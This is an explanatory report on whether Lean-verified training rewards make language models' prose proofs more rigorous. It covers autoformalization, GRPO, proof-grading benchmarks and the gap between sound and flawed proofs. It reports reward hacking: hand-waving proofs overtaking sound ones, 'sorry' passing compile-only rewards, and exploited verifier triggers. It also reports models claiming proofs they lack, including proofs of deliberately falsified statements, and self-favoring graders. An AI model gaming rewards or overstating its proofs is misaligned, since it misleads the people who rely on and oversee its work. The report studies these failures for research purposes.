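# Whether Lean-verified rewards make language models' natural-language proofs more rigorous

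## Natural-language proofs, Lean and the rewards that connect them

A natural-language proof, the kind found in textbooks and journals, mixes sentences with formulas and leaves small gaps for the reader to fill. A formal proof is written in a computer language such as Lean, and a program checks every inference. Large language models now write both. Developers can train them with a Lean-verified reward, a score that depends on whether Lean accepts a formal version of the model's work. Such training would unsurprisingly help models write Lean, but it is much harder to tell whether it also makes their natural-language proofs more rigorous. A proof is rigorous to the degree that its steps are true, follow from earlier steps and cover all cases.

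The question arises because the usual training reward ignores the argument and checks only whether a model's last number or expression matches a known answer. This final-answer reward took models from poor to near-perfect results on numerical competitions within a year, but *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) points out two limits. A model can reach the right number through bad logic or lucky errors, and a problem that asks for a proof often has no number to compare. The paper adds that models trained this way still frequently write invalid or inconsistent prose proofs.

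Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measured something close to this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). They trained a small model on 40 reasoning tasks, rewarding only the final answer. Then they gave its written reasoning to a second model, once with the question and once without, and checked whether the second model's answer stayed the same. If it did, the reasoning was enough to settle the answer. Accuracy generally rose with training, but the reasoning did worse on this check for 17 of the 40 tasks. Most of the tasks are puzzles rather than proofs, and reasoning can pass the check with steps missing. Still, the result suggests that answers can improve while the written argument gets vaguer.

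Claims about progress in "mathematical reasoning" can therefore refer to correct final answers, formal proofs that Lean accepts, or sound natural-language proofs. A program can score the first two, but a person or a language model has to read and judge the third.

### A small theorem, proved well and badly

A hurried proof that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n might read, "Since n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1), it is clearly divisible by 6." The sentence is true, but it gives no reason why the product is divisible by 6. This is an unjustified step, or hand-waving.

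A full proof starts from the same factorization and gives the reasons. The product N contains two consecutive integers, one of which is even, so N is even. For divisibility by 3, we can write n = 3q + r, where the remainder r is 0, 1 or 2. If r = 0, then 3 divides n. If r = 1, then n − 1 = 3q. If r = 2, then n + 1 = 3(q + 1). In each case 3 divides one of the factors, so N = 3k for some integer k. (Girardi's university handout, *Class Example using DA for Cases*, uses the same split into remainders.) Since N and 2k are both even, their difference N − 2k = k is also even, so N is a multiple of 6.

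A proof can also reach a true conclusion through a false step. It could end by claiming that 6 divides N because 2 and 3 both do, and the product of any two divisors of a number also divides that number. That rule is false, because 4 and 6 both divide 12 but 24 does not. Suppose the exercise instead asked for the largest integer that divides n³ − n for every n. The answer would be 6, because n = 2 gives exactly 6. A reward based only on the final answer would give full marks to the hand-waving, the careful proof and the proof that uses the false rule.

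### What Lean checks

Lean is an open-source programming language and proof assistant. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013, while at Microsoft, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. *A Formal Proof That n5 − n Is Divisible by 30* (2026) contains a short Lean proof of a close relative of the claim above. Changing 30 to 6 and the exponent 5 to 3 in that code, with new names for the intermediate facts and a comment (after two dashes) above each step, gives:

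```lean
import Mathlib

theorem six_dvd (n : ℤ) : (6 : ℤ) ∣ n^3 - n := by
  -- the claim holds for all six remainders
  have all_six : ∀ m : ZMod 6, m^3 - m = 0 := by decide
  -- so it holds for the remainder of n
  have zero_mod_six : ((n^3 - n : ℤ) : ZMod 6) = 0 := by
    push_cast
    exact all_six _
  -- remainder zero means that 6 divides the number
  exact_mod_cast (ZMod.intCast_zmod_eq_zero_iff_dvd (n^3 - n) 6).mp zero_mod_six
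```

The first line loads Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, and a new proof can cite any of it. The next line, up to the symbol ":=", states that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n. The rest is the proof, written as tactics, which are commands that transform the current goal until nothing remains to prove. "ZMod 6" is arithmetic with the six remainders modulo 6. The tactic "decide" tries all six, and m³ − m equals 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, which are all zero modulo 6. The remaining lines carry that result back to the integer n.

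The Lean proof does not factor n³ − n. It takes a different route from the prose proof, so Lean's acceptance of it is not evidence that the prose proof was sound.

Tactics construct a candidate proof, which Lean's core, called the kernel, then checks against the rules of the logic, so an accidental bug in a tactic does not produce a false theorem. Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, "sorry". Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, explain that Lean accepts a theorem with "sorry" in place of its proof but issues a warning. The placeholder relies on an axiom that, according to Lean's reference manual, can prove anything. A training reward based only on whether the file compiles without errors would therefore give full marks to "sorry".

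The Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones. For such cases, Lean's developers recommend a tool named comparator. It checks that the submitted theorems exactly match the statements in a trusted file, rejects any axiom outside a permitted list, and can run the proofs through several independent kernels.

Even then, acceptance guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. The formal statement may still not mean what its author intended, as both the manual and Liehr and colleagues stress. If someone had typed 3 instead of 6 in the example, Lean would have accepted a true theorem that was different from the intended one.

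Until recently, translating prose proofs into a formal language such as Lean took a great deal of human labor. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. Autoformalization, in which an AI model does the translating, became practical in 2026. Hales reports that in September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that its system produced in 11 days. *Mathesis* (2025) describes one way to train such a model, called an autoformalizer, to translate theorem statements. The autoformalizer is rewarded only when Lean accepts the translated statement as well-formed, with "sorry" in place of its proof, and a language model judges that the translation preserves the meaning. Lean can't check the meaning, so that part of the reward depends on the language model's opinion.

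### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy that produces outputs. A procedure scores each output, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, sensibly requires the reward to be reliable enough that optimizing it improves performance on the real task, even if the reward is imperfect. It is an open question whether a reward from Lean meets that condition when the real task is writing rigorous prose.

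A common algorithm is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each problem the policy writes a group of outputs, and each output i gets a reward rᵢ. The algorithm computes an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage while lowering the rest. Suppose the policy writes eight Lean proofs of one theorem and Lean accepts two. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The two accepted proofs get an advantage of about +1.73, the six failures about −0.58. Two further terms limit how far one update can move the model and how far it drifts from its starting point. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches nothing, however bad the proofs were, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small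 Search Agents* (2026) spells out. Theorems far beyond the policy's reach are useless for this kind of training, and so are theorems it always proves.

Rewards from Lean can apply to a whole proof or to its individual steps. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) uses the simplest whole-proof reward, which is 1 if the Lean code proves the theorem and 0 if not. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also uses Lean to reward individual reasoning steps.

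With whole-proof rewards, GRPO gives all correct responses to a problem the same advantage, which *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as indifference among correct answers. Two Lean proofs that pass therefore earn the same credit, even if one lays out its reasoning in comments and named steps and the other is a single opaque command. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) observes that a terse tactic can be valid with hardly any explanation.

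### Four ways to put Lean into the reward

The most common design is direct Lean training, in which the policy writes Lean code and earns a reward if Lean accepts it. Many such policies first write a plan in prose. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes Kimina-Prover, a model whose output interleaves natural-language reasoning with snippets of Lean. GRPO typically assigns one advantage to a whole output, so the plan receives the same credit as the code when the code passes, even though Lean checks only the code.

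In a second design, translated prose, the policy writes an ordinary proof and an autoformalizer translates it into Lean for checking. The reward then applies to the prose, but only through the translation, which can depart from the original proof. *AIProver* (2026), for example, instructs its translating agent to produce a faithful statement and a complete Lean proof, but describes the informal proof as a guide to follow "where you can". If the agent repairs a gap without reporting it, the policy would be rewarded for a flawed prose proof.

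The computation required is another obstacle to translating whole proofs. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) ran GRPO for 500 updates, with 64 proofs per update and eight responses per proof, for a total of 256,000 responses to score. A run of that size on translated prose would need 256,000 translations. *JURY-RL* (2026) requires less computation because it translates only the question and the proposed answer, so Lean verifies the answer but not the written argument.

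With annotated prose, the model writes each step twice, once as a sentence and once as a short, machine-checkable formal statement. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) first had 7-billion-parameter models write Lean next to their prose. Little of it compiled, and what did compile relied on generic tactics and diverged from the prose. So they instead had the models give, for each step, only a conclusion in formal notation, the rule it uses and the earlier steps it depends on. A formal prover checks every step. The reward is 1.0 if the answer is right and all steps pass, 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and 0 otherwise.

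Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, using a logic solver instead of Lean. The solver takes the premises a step cites, adds the negation of the step's conclusion, and looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the conclusion follows from the premises and later steps can build on it. Credit for a correct final answer goes only to the steps that the answer depends on. Both systems check the formal annotations, and the sentences next to them get credit without being checked themselves. Chen and colleagues concede that the extracted statements may not cover all of the reasoning.

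Finally, Lean can help train a model that checks natural-language proofs. In Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' system, one model writes proofs in which every sentence has a matching Lean step, without getting feedback from Lean. Lean then checks the steps in order. The system labels the steps before the first failure "correct", and the failing step and all later ones "incorrect". A second model discards cases where only the Lean syntax was at fault. The sentences and their labels are then used to train a proof checker that grades prose without Lean. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used it to pick the best of several proofs, but a developer could also use its scores as a training reward. That reward would apply directly to the prose, but it would come from a model trained on Lean's results rather than from Lean itself, so it would include the model's errors.

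### Why the gains might carry over, and why they might not

There is good reason to expect training with Lean to improve prose that it never rewarded directly. Lean has no equivalent of "clearly", and a proof that omits a case fails because it leaves a goal open. A model that must pass this check many thousands of times may learn to list its cases and state its side conditions, and it may carry these habits into prose because the same network writes both. The plans that precede the Lean code provide a concrete mechanism, because if sound plans lead to accepted code more often than unsound ones, training makes sound plans more likely. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that Lean-grounded data does transfer to informal reasoning, but their evidence is about judging proofs, not writing them.

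The opposing view is that Lean rewards will improve Lean proofs but not natural-language ones. Much of what a policy learns from these rewards is specific to Lean. It can learn when "decide" will prove a goal, but such a proof doesn't show a human reader why the theorem holds. It also has to learn distinctions that hardly matter on paper. When Smith (2025), in *A simple number theory problem to practice lean basics*, asked other users for help in proving that 42 divides n⁷ − n, one step failed because Lean treats a congruence modulo 7 and an equality between remainders as different things. Kenny Lau, who replied, called this a trap for mathematicians. Learning to avoid it does not make natural-language proofs more rigorous. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI for formal mathematics, warns that informal and formal benchmarks test different objects, and that better answers or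 rubric scores do not by themselves demonstrate formal proving ability. By the same reasoning, better results in Lean do not by themselves demonstrate more rigorous natural-language proofs.

How much this disagreement matters depends on the training design. If a model is trained directly on Lean, any improvement in its stand-alone prose proofs has to come from transfer. If the prose is annotated with formal statements, transfer is needed only for what those statements leave out. If a Lean-trained checker scores the prose, the policy needs no transfer from Lean, but the checker does, because it has to recognize in ordinary sentences the errors that Lean caught in code.

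## How the rigor of a natural-language proof is measured

A proof that 6 divides n³ − n has to show, among other things, that 3 divides (n − 1)n(n + 1). It can go wrong there in three ways:

- A false claim: "One of any two consecutive integers is a multiple of 3, so 3 divides (n − 1)n."
- A true but unjustified step: "The product (n − 1)n(n + 1) is clearly a multiple of 3."
- A missing case: "If n = 3q, then 3 divides n, and if n = 3q + 1, then 3 divides n − 1, so 3 always divides the product."

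Training could easily reduce one of these faults and leave the others. Suppose the reward comes from a program that tries to prove each written step from the steps before it. The program would reject the false claim, but it would probably accept the unjustified step because it can find the missing argument itself. It could accept the incomplete list of cases for the same reason, since both cases are correct and the conclusion is true. A policy trained on this reward would learn to avoid false claims, but it would get no extra reward for explaining true ones. It might even learn to write more vaguely, because a vague proof makes fewer claims that could be false. A reward for detail could have the opposite effect, producing longer explanations with more places to make a mistake.

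### What graders count as an error

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) marks each proof from 0 to 7, and many evaluations of AI proofs copy this scale. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives four reference grades: 7 for a complete and rigorous proof, 6 for a nearly correct one with minor errors, 1 for some relevant results and 0 for nothing useful. Its expert markers could award any whole number from 0 to 7. Luong, Hwang and colleagues note that Olympiad markers usually agree, but deciding whether a claim has enough detail is partly subjective.

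A mark out of 7 depends on two abilities, finding a proof and writing it rigorously. A model that gets better at finding the key idea will gain marks even if it writes as carelessly as before. The mark also doesn't show what kind of fault the grader found. A 6 can mean an arithmetic slip or a small gap in the logic, and a 0 can mean a bogus proof presented with confidence or an admission of failure.

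Luong and colleagues built two benchmarks on this scale. IMO-ProofBench has 60 problems that require proofs, half basic and half advanced. IMO-GradingBench tests graders on 1,000 AI-written solutions that experts have marked. The grader sees only the problem and the solution, and must choose one of four categories. The best model in 2025 chose correctly 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

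The same researchers' automatic grader, which gets a reference solution and marking guidelines, has much better reported results. Its average scores for 14 models had a correlation of 0.93 with the human averages on the advanced problems. But averaging over 30 problems hides mistakes on individual proofs. In one case, the grader failed to catch a step that wrongly inferred B ≥ C from A ≥ B and A ≥ C. A training reward scores one proof at a time, so accuracy on single proofs matters more here than ranking models well.

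Other benchmarks label individual steps. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 52 annotators judged 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that three leading models wrote for recent olympiad problems. A step is wrong if it contains a false calculation, an unfounded leap or a misapplied theorem, or if it depends on an earlier wrong step. If a proof omits a case entirely, no written step contains the error, so the annotators mark the conclusion as wrong. They are more lenient toward a step such as "Case 2 follows by a similar argument", which passes if the annotator works through the missing argument and confirms that it carries over.

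In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts to find the earliest error in each of 3,400 solutions. A missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, so "clearly a multiple of 3" could pass without proof. The experts did not record the type of error. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts could not agree on them, and disputes over missing detail may well be common among those. A model's proofs could therefore meet ProcessBench's standard and still leave many steps unjustified.

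The labels that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues derive from Lean are stricter, because the first unjustified step counts as wrong even if it is true. These labels also come closest to separating the three faults, because a language model sorts the errors into classes that include unjustified assumptions, missing cases or side conditions, and several kinds of false claim. But the class for inequalities includes both wrong bounds and bounds that only lack a justification.

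Another measure is the share of a proof's steps that a formal tool accepts. This needs no human marker, but it counts a step as an error whenever its formal version fails, and many such failures have nothing to do with the mathematics. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attributed 120 steps that had failed in Lean to the formalization and another 60 to mathematical errors. They then had a language model audit all 180 without seeing these labels. It judged 103 of the 120 to be sound, and even 26 of the 60.

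The share of accepted steps also depends on how finely a model divides its argument. A ten-step proof with one false step scores 90%. If the model adds ten trivial true steps, the score rises to 95%, but the proof is still wrong.

### Right answers with faulty proofs

ProcessBench gives the most direct evidence of a gap between answers and proofs, because it checks both in the same solutions. Among solutions with a correct final answer, experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so the percentages are dated, but they show that a correct answer to a hard problem can be weak evidence of a sound argument.

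Luong and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's o3 model. The problem is to find every strictly increasing function g from the real numbers onto the real numbers that satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. The model tried functions of the form g(x) = ax + b, found g(x) = 5x, and declared it the only solution. The answer is correct, but the proof never considers nonlinear functions. It would get full marks under a final-answer reward but few or none from an olympiad marker.

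Their scores from 2025 show the same gap across models:

| Model | Final answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

The columns use different problems, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap. Difficulty is a weak explanation for the basic proofs, though, because the basic set leaves out the hardest olympiad level, which the final-answer set includes. Gemini Deep Think did better on basic proofs than on final answers, so the gap is not inevitable. Scores on the advanced set have also risen since then. Wizwand's leaderboard *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench* lists 91.9% for a system called Aletheia in March 2026.

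### Expert-graded proofs in 2025 and 2026

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025), the best-known early test of AI proofs, gave 11 models four attempts at each of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Two experts marked every solution out of 7, using a scheme the team had written in advance. The marking was anonymous for six of the models but not fully anonymous for the five added later.

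The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 10.3, o3 got 9.1 and o4-mini got 8.0. The other seven averaged 2 points or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Nearly all the solutions nevertheless included a claim of success. The team reports only two exceptions, both attempts by o3 that contained an admission that it had no rigorous proof.

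The markers recorded the first serious fault in each solution as one of logic, assumption, creativity or calculation. Logic faults were the most common, but that category includes both fallacies and unjustified leaps, so it does not separate false steps from unexplained ones. In more specific comments, the team noted that o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial, and that several models checked small numbers and asserted that the pattern always held. QwQ correctly found that the answer to one problem was all even numbers, then gave "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer, which is plausible.

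The results were very different a year later. On the 2026 USAMO, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.2%, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a report on the evaluation platform MathArena. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%. A jury of three language models graded the proofs first, and people then reviewed every solution. The jury's scores were nearly identical to the final ones, though this might be weaker evidence of the jury's accuracy if the reviewers could see its grades.

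MathArena also entered AI proofs in two university-level contests. Official graders gave a DeepSeek system 86% on the 2025 Putnam competition, knowing that an AI had written the proofs. The official jury of the 2025 Miklós Schweitzer contest graded proofs without knowing that an AI had written them, which is the better design.

Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports on the second round of First Proof in 2026, in which paid experts graded AI solutions to ten research problems from working mathematicians. The best system, which let a ChatGPT model consult other companies' models, got six or seven essentially right. The graders accepted proofs with minor flaws that looked easy to fix, so a passing proof could still contain small unjustified steps.

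A model can score well on olympiad problems and still claim to have proved false statements. In another MathArena test, researchers altered statements from recent papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.4 claimed to have a proof about 62% of the time, despite its near-perfect USAMO score. GPT-5.5 did so about 28% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 more than 95%. Olympiad scores don't measure this because the problems ask for proofs of true statements.

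### Scoring a model with the checker that trained it

Many training experiments reduce human marking by using the same proof checker model for the reward and the final evaluation, which makes the evidence circular. The checker's score reflects both the proof's rigor and the checker's biases, such as a tendency to favor confident phrasing or overlook missing cases. Training raises the score in whichever way is easiest, so a higher score from the same checker doesn't show whether the proofs became more rigorous or just fit its biases better.

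These biases can be large. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini grade the 2025 USAMO solutions, it gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, compared with 0.9 from the human markers. The stronger o4-mini came closer to the human marks, but it favored OpenAI's models, including itself. Newer graders are better, but not all are accurate. On the 2026 USAMO, GPT-5.4's scores for three leading models were within one percentage point of the final human-reviewed scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own proofs 85.7% instead of 74.4%, but self-preference doesn't fully explain its errors, because it inflated Claude Opus 4.6's score even more, from 47.0% to 66.1%.

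Pandit and colleagues found that weak checkers mostly err by accepting incorrect steps. Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of the correct steps in their benchmark, but also about 90% of the incorrect ones. GPT-5 caught 79% of the incorrect steps. Another checker approved a proof by cases that omitted one of the cases. A policy trained with such a checker would earn full reward for incomplete proofs, and evaluating the policy with the same checker would not reveal the gaps.

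A grader may give higher scores to proofs in a familiar style even when the models' names are hidden. The coding-tool company Cline tested models on the 2026 IMO and used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 to grade the anonymized proofs (*deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents*). GPT-5.5 comes from the same developer as GPT-5.6 Sol, the reference model, which got a perfect score.

A Lean-verified reward can lead to circular evidence, even though writing style doesn't affect Lean's kernel. If the reward is the share of steps that pass a formal check, a rise in that share shows only that training worked as designed. The model may have learned to write sentences that an autoformalizer translates easily, or to pad its proofs with trivial steps. A milder version of the problem affects Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' own benchmark, which comes from the same pipeline and the same Claude models as their training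 data. They sensibly base most of their case on four outside benchmarks.

### The minimum standard of evidence

To show that a Lean-verified reward makes prose proofs more rigorous, an experiment first needs human graders who do not know which model wrote each proof. Human grading is slow. Annotators for Hard2Verify spent an average of 90 minutes on each solution, before any review. A model grader is an acceptable substitute if it was not used in the training, is not closely related to the models it grades, and agrees with human marks on individual proofs of a similar kind.

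The experiment also needs a matched control, in which the same starting model is trained on the same problems for the same number of updates, but with a reward that does not use Lean. The best USAMO score by a model rose from 30% to 98% in about a year, while models changed in many ways at once. If researchers only compared a model before and after training, they could attribute to Lean gains that any additional mathematical training would have produced.

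Finally, the markers have to count faults by type. If 100 proofs contain 20 false claims, 20 unjustified steps and 10 missing cases before training, and 5, 35 and 10 afterward, the total stays at 50 even though the model has replaced false claims with unjustified steps. The markers should also count every fault in each proof, because stopping at the first would miss any later ones.

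## What a Lean-based reward can teach about written proofs, in theory

Suppose the policy in the translated-prose design earns a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the autoformalizer's version of its proof and 0 if not. Assume also that the theorem's statement already has a correct Lean version, so only the proof needs translating. A short calculation then shows when this reward favors rigor.

### Only the gap matters

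Suppose the policy writes a sound proof of some theorem with probability p and a flawed one otherwise. Let a be the probability that a sound proof earns the reward, and b the probability that a flawed one does. The expected reward is

R = pa + (1 − p)b

Training changes p indirectly, by adjusting scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities. With two options, only the difference z between their scores counts, and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), so

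dR/dz = p(1 − p)(a − b)

This gradient measures how strongly training pushes the model toward soundness. If a = b, the gradient is zero, even if Lean accepts nearly everything. If b is larger than a, training makes the proofs worse.

If p = 0.5 and a = 0.7, the gradient is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 when b = 0.6, and 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.1625 when b = 0.05, which is 6.5 times as large. Lean accepts more proofs overall in the first case (65%, compared with 37.5%), so a high acceptance rate can occur with a very weak training signal.

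GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(R(1 − R)) when every reward is 0 or 1. This is about 0.48 for both values of b, so the division preserves the contrast between them. The average advantage of a sound proof exceeds that of a flawed one by about 0.21 when b = 0.6 and by about 1.34 when b = 0.05.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze the same gap under its statistical name, Youden's index. In their equations, the share of bad outputs falls to zero as long as the gap stays positive, so errors in the reward affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. On this analysis, b = 0.6 would slow learning without changing the final result. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative.

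Real training runs are finite, though, and wrong acceptances seem to do more damage than wrong rejections. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists the final scores from the Python experiment. The score was 20.8 with clean rewards. With a gap of 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances. A bigger problem for prose proofs is that b averages over very different kinds of flawed proof, and training can change how common each kind is.

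### How a flawed proof earns the reward

*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives two elementary examples of what can go wrong, then turns to OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

An incorrect prose proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1 uses the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the claim that both factors are nonnegative. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0, the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1, and the factor x − 1 is negative. When a user asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). In training, the policy would have earned full reward for a prose proof with two false claims.

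The other theorem is that the trace of A², the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative if A is a real symmetric matrix. The prose proof is correct. It changes to a basis in which A is diagonal with entries λᵢ, so the trace is the sum of the squares λᵢ². The model's Lean proof skips the change of basis and expands the trace as the sum of all products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, each equal to aᵢⱼ² by symmetry. The reward would go to a sound proof here, but the same Lean code would also have passed if the prose had got the diagonalization wrong, so this kind of acceptance raises both a and b.

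In the extreme case, an autoformalizer could ignore the prose and prove 70% of theorems by itself. Then a and b would both be 0.7, and the policy would learn nothing about rigor. A better autoformalizer can therefore make the reward worse, because it can repair more flawed proofs.

The usual procedure encourages such rescues because the autoformalizer revises its code until Lean accepts it. As Bastounis and colleagues point out, an incorrect original proof gives the autoformalizer an incentive to find a different one. Lean doesn't prevent this, because its kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as interchangeable (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*).

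Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, systematically tested seven models, which gives a better idea of how common this is than two chatbot exchanges. They changed a single number or symbol in a written proof, for example "rewrite 4 as 2²" to "rewrite 4 as 5²", and checked whether the change appeared in the Lean version. Four theorem provers and the general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the change in 6.3% of classifiable outputs on average, and mostly restored the original. Two systems built for translating proofs kept it in 26.1% and 41.8%.

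These figures include Lean code that does not compile, so they are not estimates of b. Even when the proofs were unaltered, the strongest model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got at most 26.4% of its translations fully right. Still, the figures suggest that current autoformalizers normally make repairs when they have to produce a whole proof.

### Sound proofs that Lean rejects

The gap also narrows when *a* falls. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates undergraduates' linear algebra proofs into Lean step by step. Of 56 fully correct proofs, the system marked 11 as wrong and 4 as incomplete, so *a* is about 0.73. It passed very few flawed proofs, so overall it is close to the favorable example above.

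Some sound steps failed because the prover lacked a lemma for an unusual approach. Others failed because a student wrote P = UΣV without declaring the letters as matrices, so the system could read them as real numbers. A policy trained on this reward would learn to declare its variables, which is a modest gain in rigor, but it would also learn to avoid unusual approaches, which does not make proofs more rigorous.

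Phrasing also affects whether a proof is translated correctly. When Gui and colleagues reworded correct proofs without changing the mathematics, one prover's rate of fully correct translations rose from 1.2% to 12.7%, while another system's fell from 21.3% to 17.6%. A policy could therefore raise its reward just by learning which style the autoformalizer translates best.

However, a low a does less harm than a high b. With p = 0.5, a = 0.2 and b = 0.01, the difference in average advantage is 0.62, about three times what it was with a = 0.7 and b = 0.6. Some computation would be wasted, because all eight proofs in a group would fail about 41% of the time and the model would learn nothing from those groups.

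### Why "clearly" can cost nothing

Lean can reject a false claim, but an automated prover can often fill in an unjustified step by itself, as in the earlier example of divisibility by 3. Autoformalizers often do this too. In another test, Gui and colleagues deleted the justification for a step and left only its conclusion. On a set of competition and course problems, the seven models supplied a missing argument in 57% to 86% of classifiable outputs. Filling such gaps is useful in a theorem prover, but it hides the missing justification that a reward for rigor should penalize.

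Writing out more steps can even reduce the reward. Guo and colleagues found that their system rejected about 4% of the correct steps it had translated faithfully. If each step of a sound proof independently had a 4% chance of rejection, a nine-step proof would pass about 69% of the time (0.96⁹). The same argument written in three steps, with automation filling the gaps, would pass about 88% of the time (0.96³).

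With round numbers, this is enough to break the optimistic prediction that any positive gap leads to sound proofs. Suppose a policy's output starts like this:

| Kind of proof | Share | Chance of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 0.70 |
| True but hand-waving | 20% | 0.90 |
| Contains a false claim | 30% | 0.05 |

Averaged over the two flawed kinds, b is 0.39, so the gap is 0.31. Training at first makes false claims rarer and both sound proofs and hand-waving more common. Once the false claims are gone, all the remaining flawed proofs are hand-waving, so b is 0.9 and the gap is −0.2. Training then replaces sound proofs with hand-waving. The policy's reward rises throughout, even though it ends up writing true statements with poor reasons.

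Experiments outside mathematical proofs show how severe this can get. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes planting errors in an otherwise correct verifier, so that certain patterns in a response trigger a wrong verdict. Gupta and Joshi report that in arithmetic tasks of this kind, a verifier that wrongly accepted responses with the trigger "python" left the model with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. This fits the calculation above, in which hand-waving takes over only if it passes more often than careful proof.

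*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that developers generally cannot detect wrongly accepted outputs from what they observe during this kind of training. The paper proposes auditing some outputs for correctness and using the results to adjust the reward. Auditors of prose proofs would have to look for missing reasons as well as false claims.

### Ambiguity and the halting problem

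Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program ever stops. No algorithm can decide this for every program.

Their example is a textbook that lists polynomials with integer coefficients. For one polynomial q, the author defines n as the least natural number for which q(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if n exists, but if n doesn't exist, r is undefined and the remark has no faithful translation. When k is at least 9, no algorithm can determine for every polynomial whether n exists, even with access to a device that solves the halting problem, and more elaborate versions of the example are harder still.

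Lean makes the mistake easy to miss. If q is x₁ + x₂ − n, then q = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so the number the author defined does not exist. But Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The Lean version therefore takes n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity.

The theorem implies little about everyday proofs because it concerns an autoformalizer that must handle every member of an infinite family correctly, either by translating it faithfully or by reporting that no faithful translation exists. An autoformalizer used for training doesn't have to settle every case. If it withholds the reward whenever it cannot prove that a defined object exists, it will reject some sound proofs, which lowers a, but it won't accept proofs that rely on objects that don't exist. Useful training needs a large gap between a and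 b, which an imperfect translator can provide.

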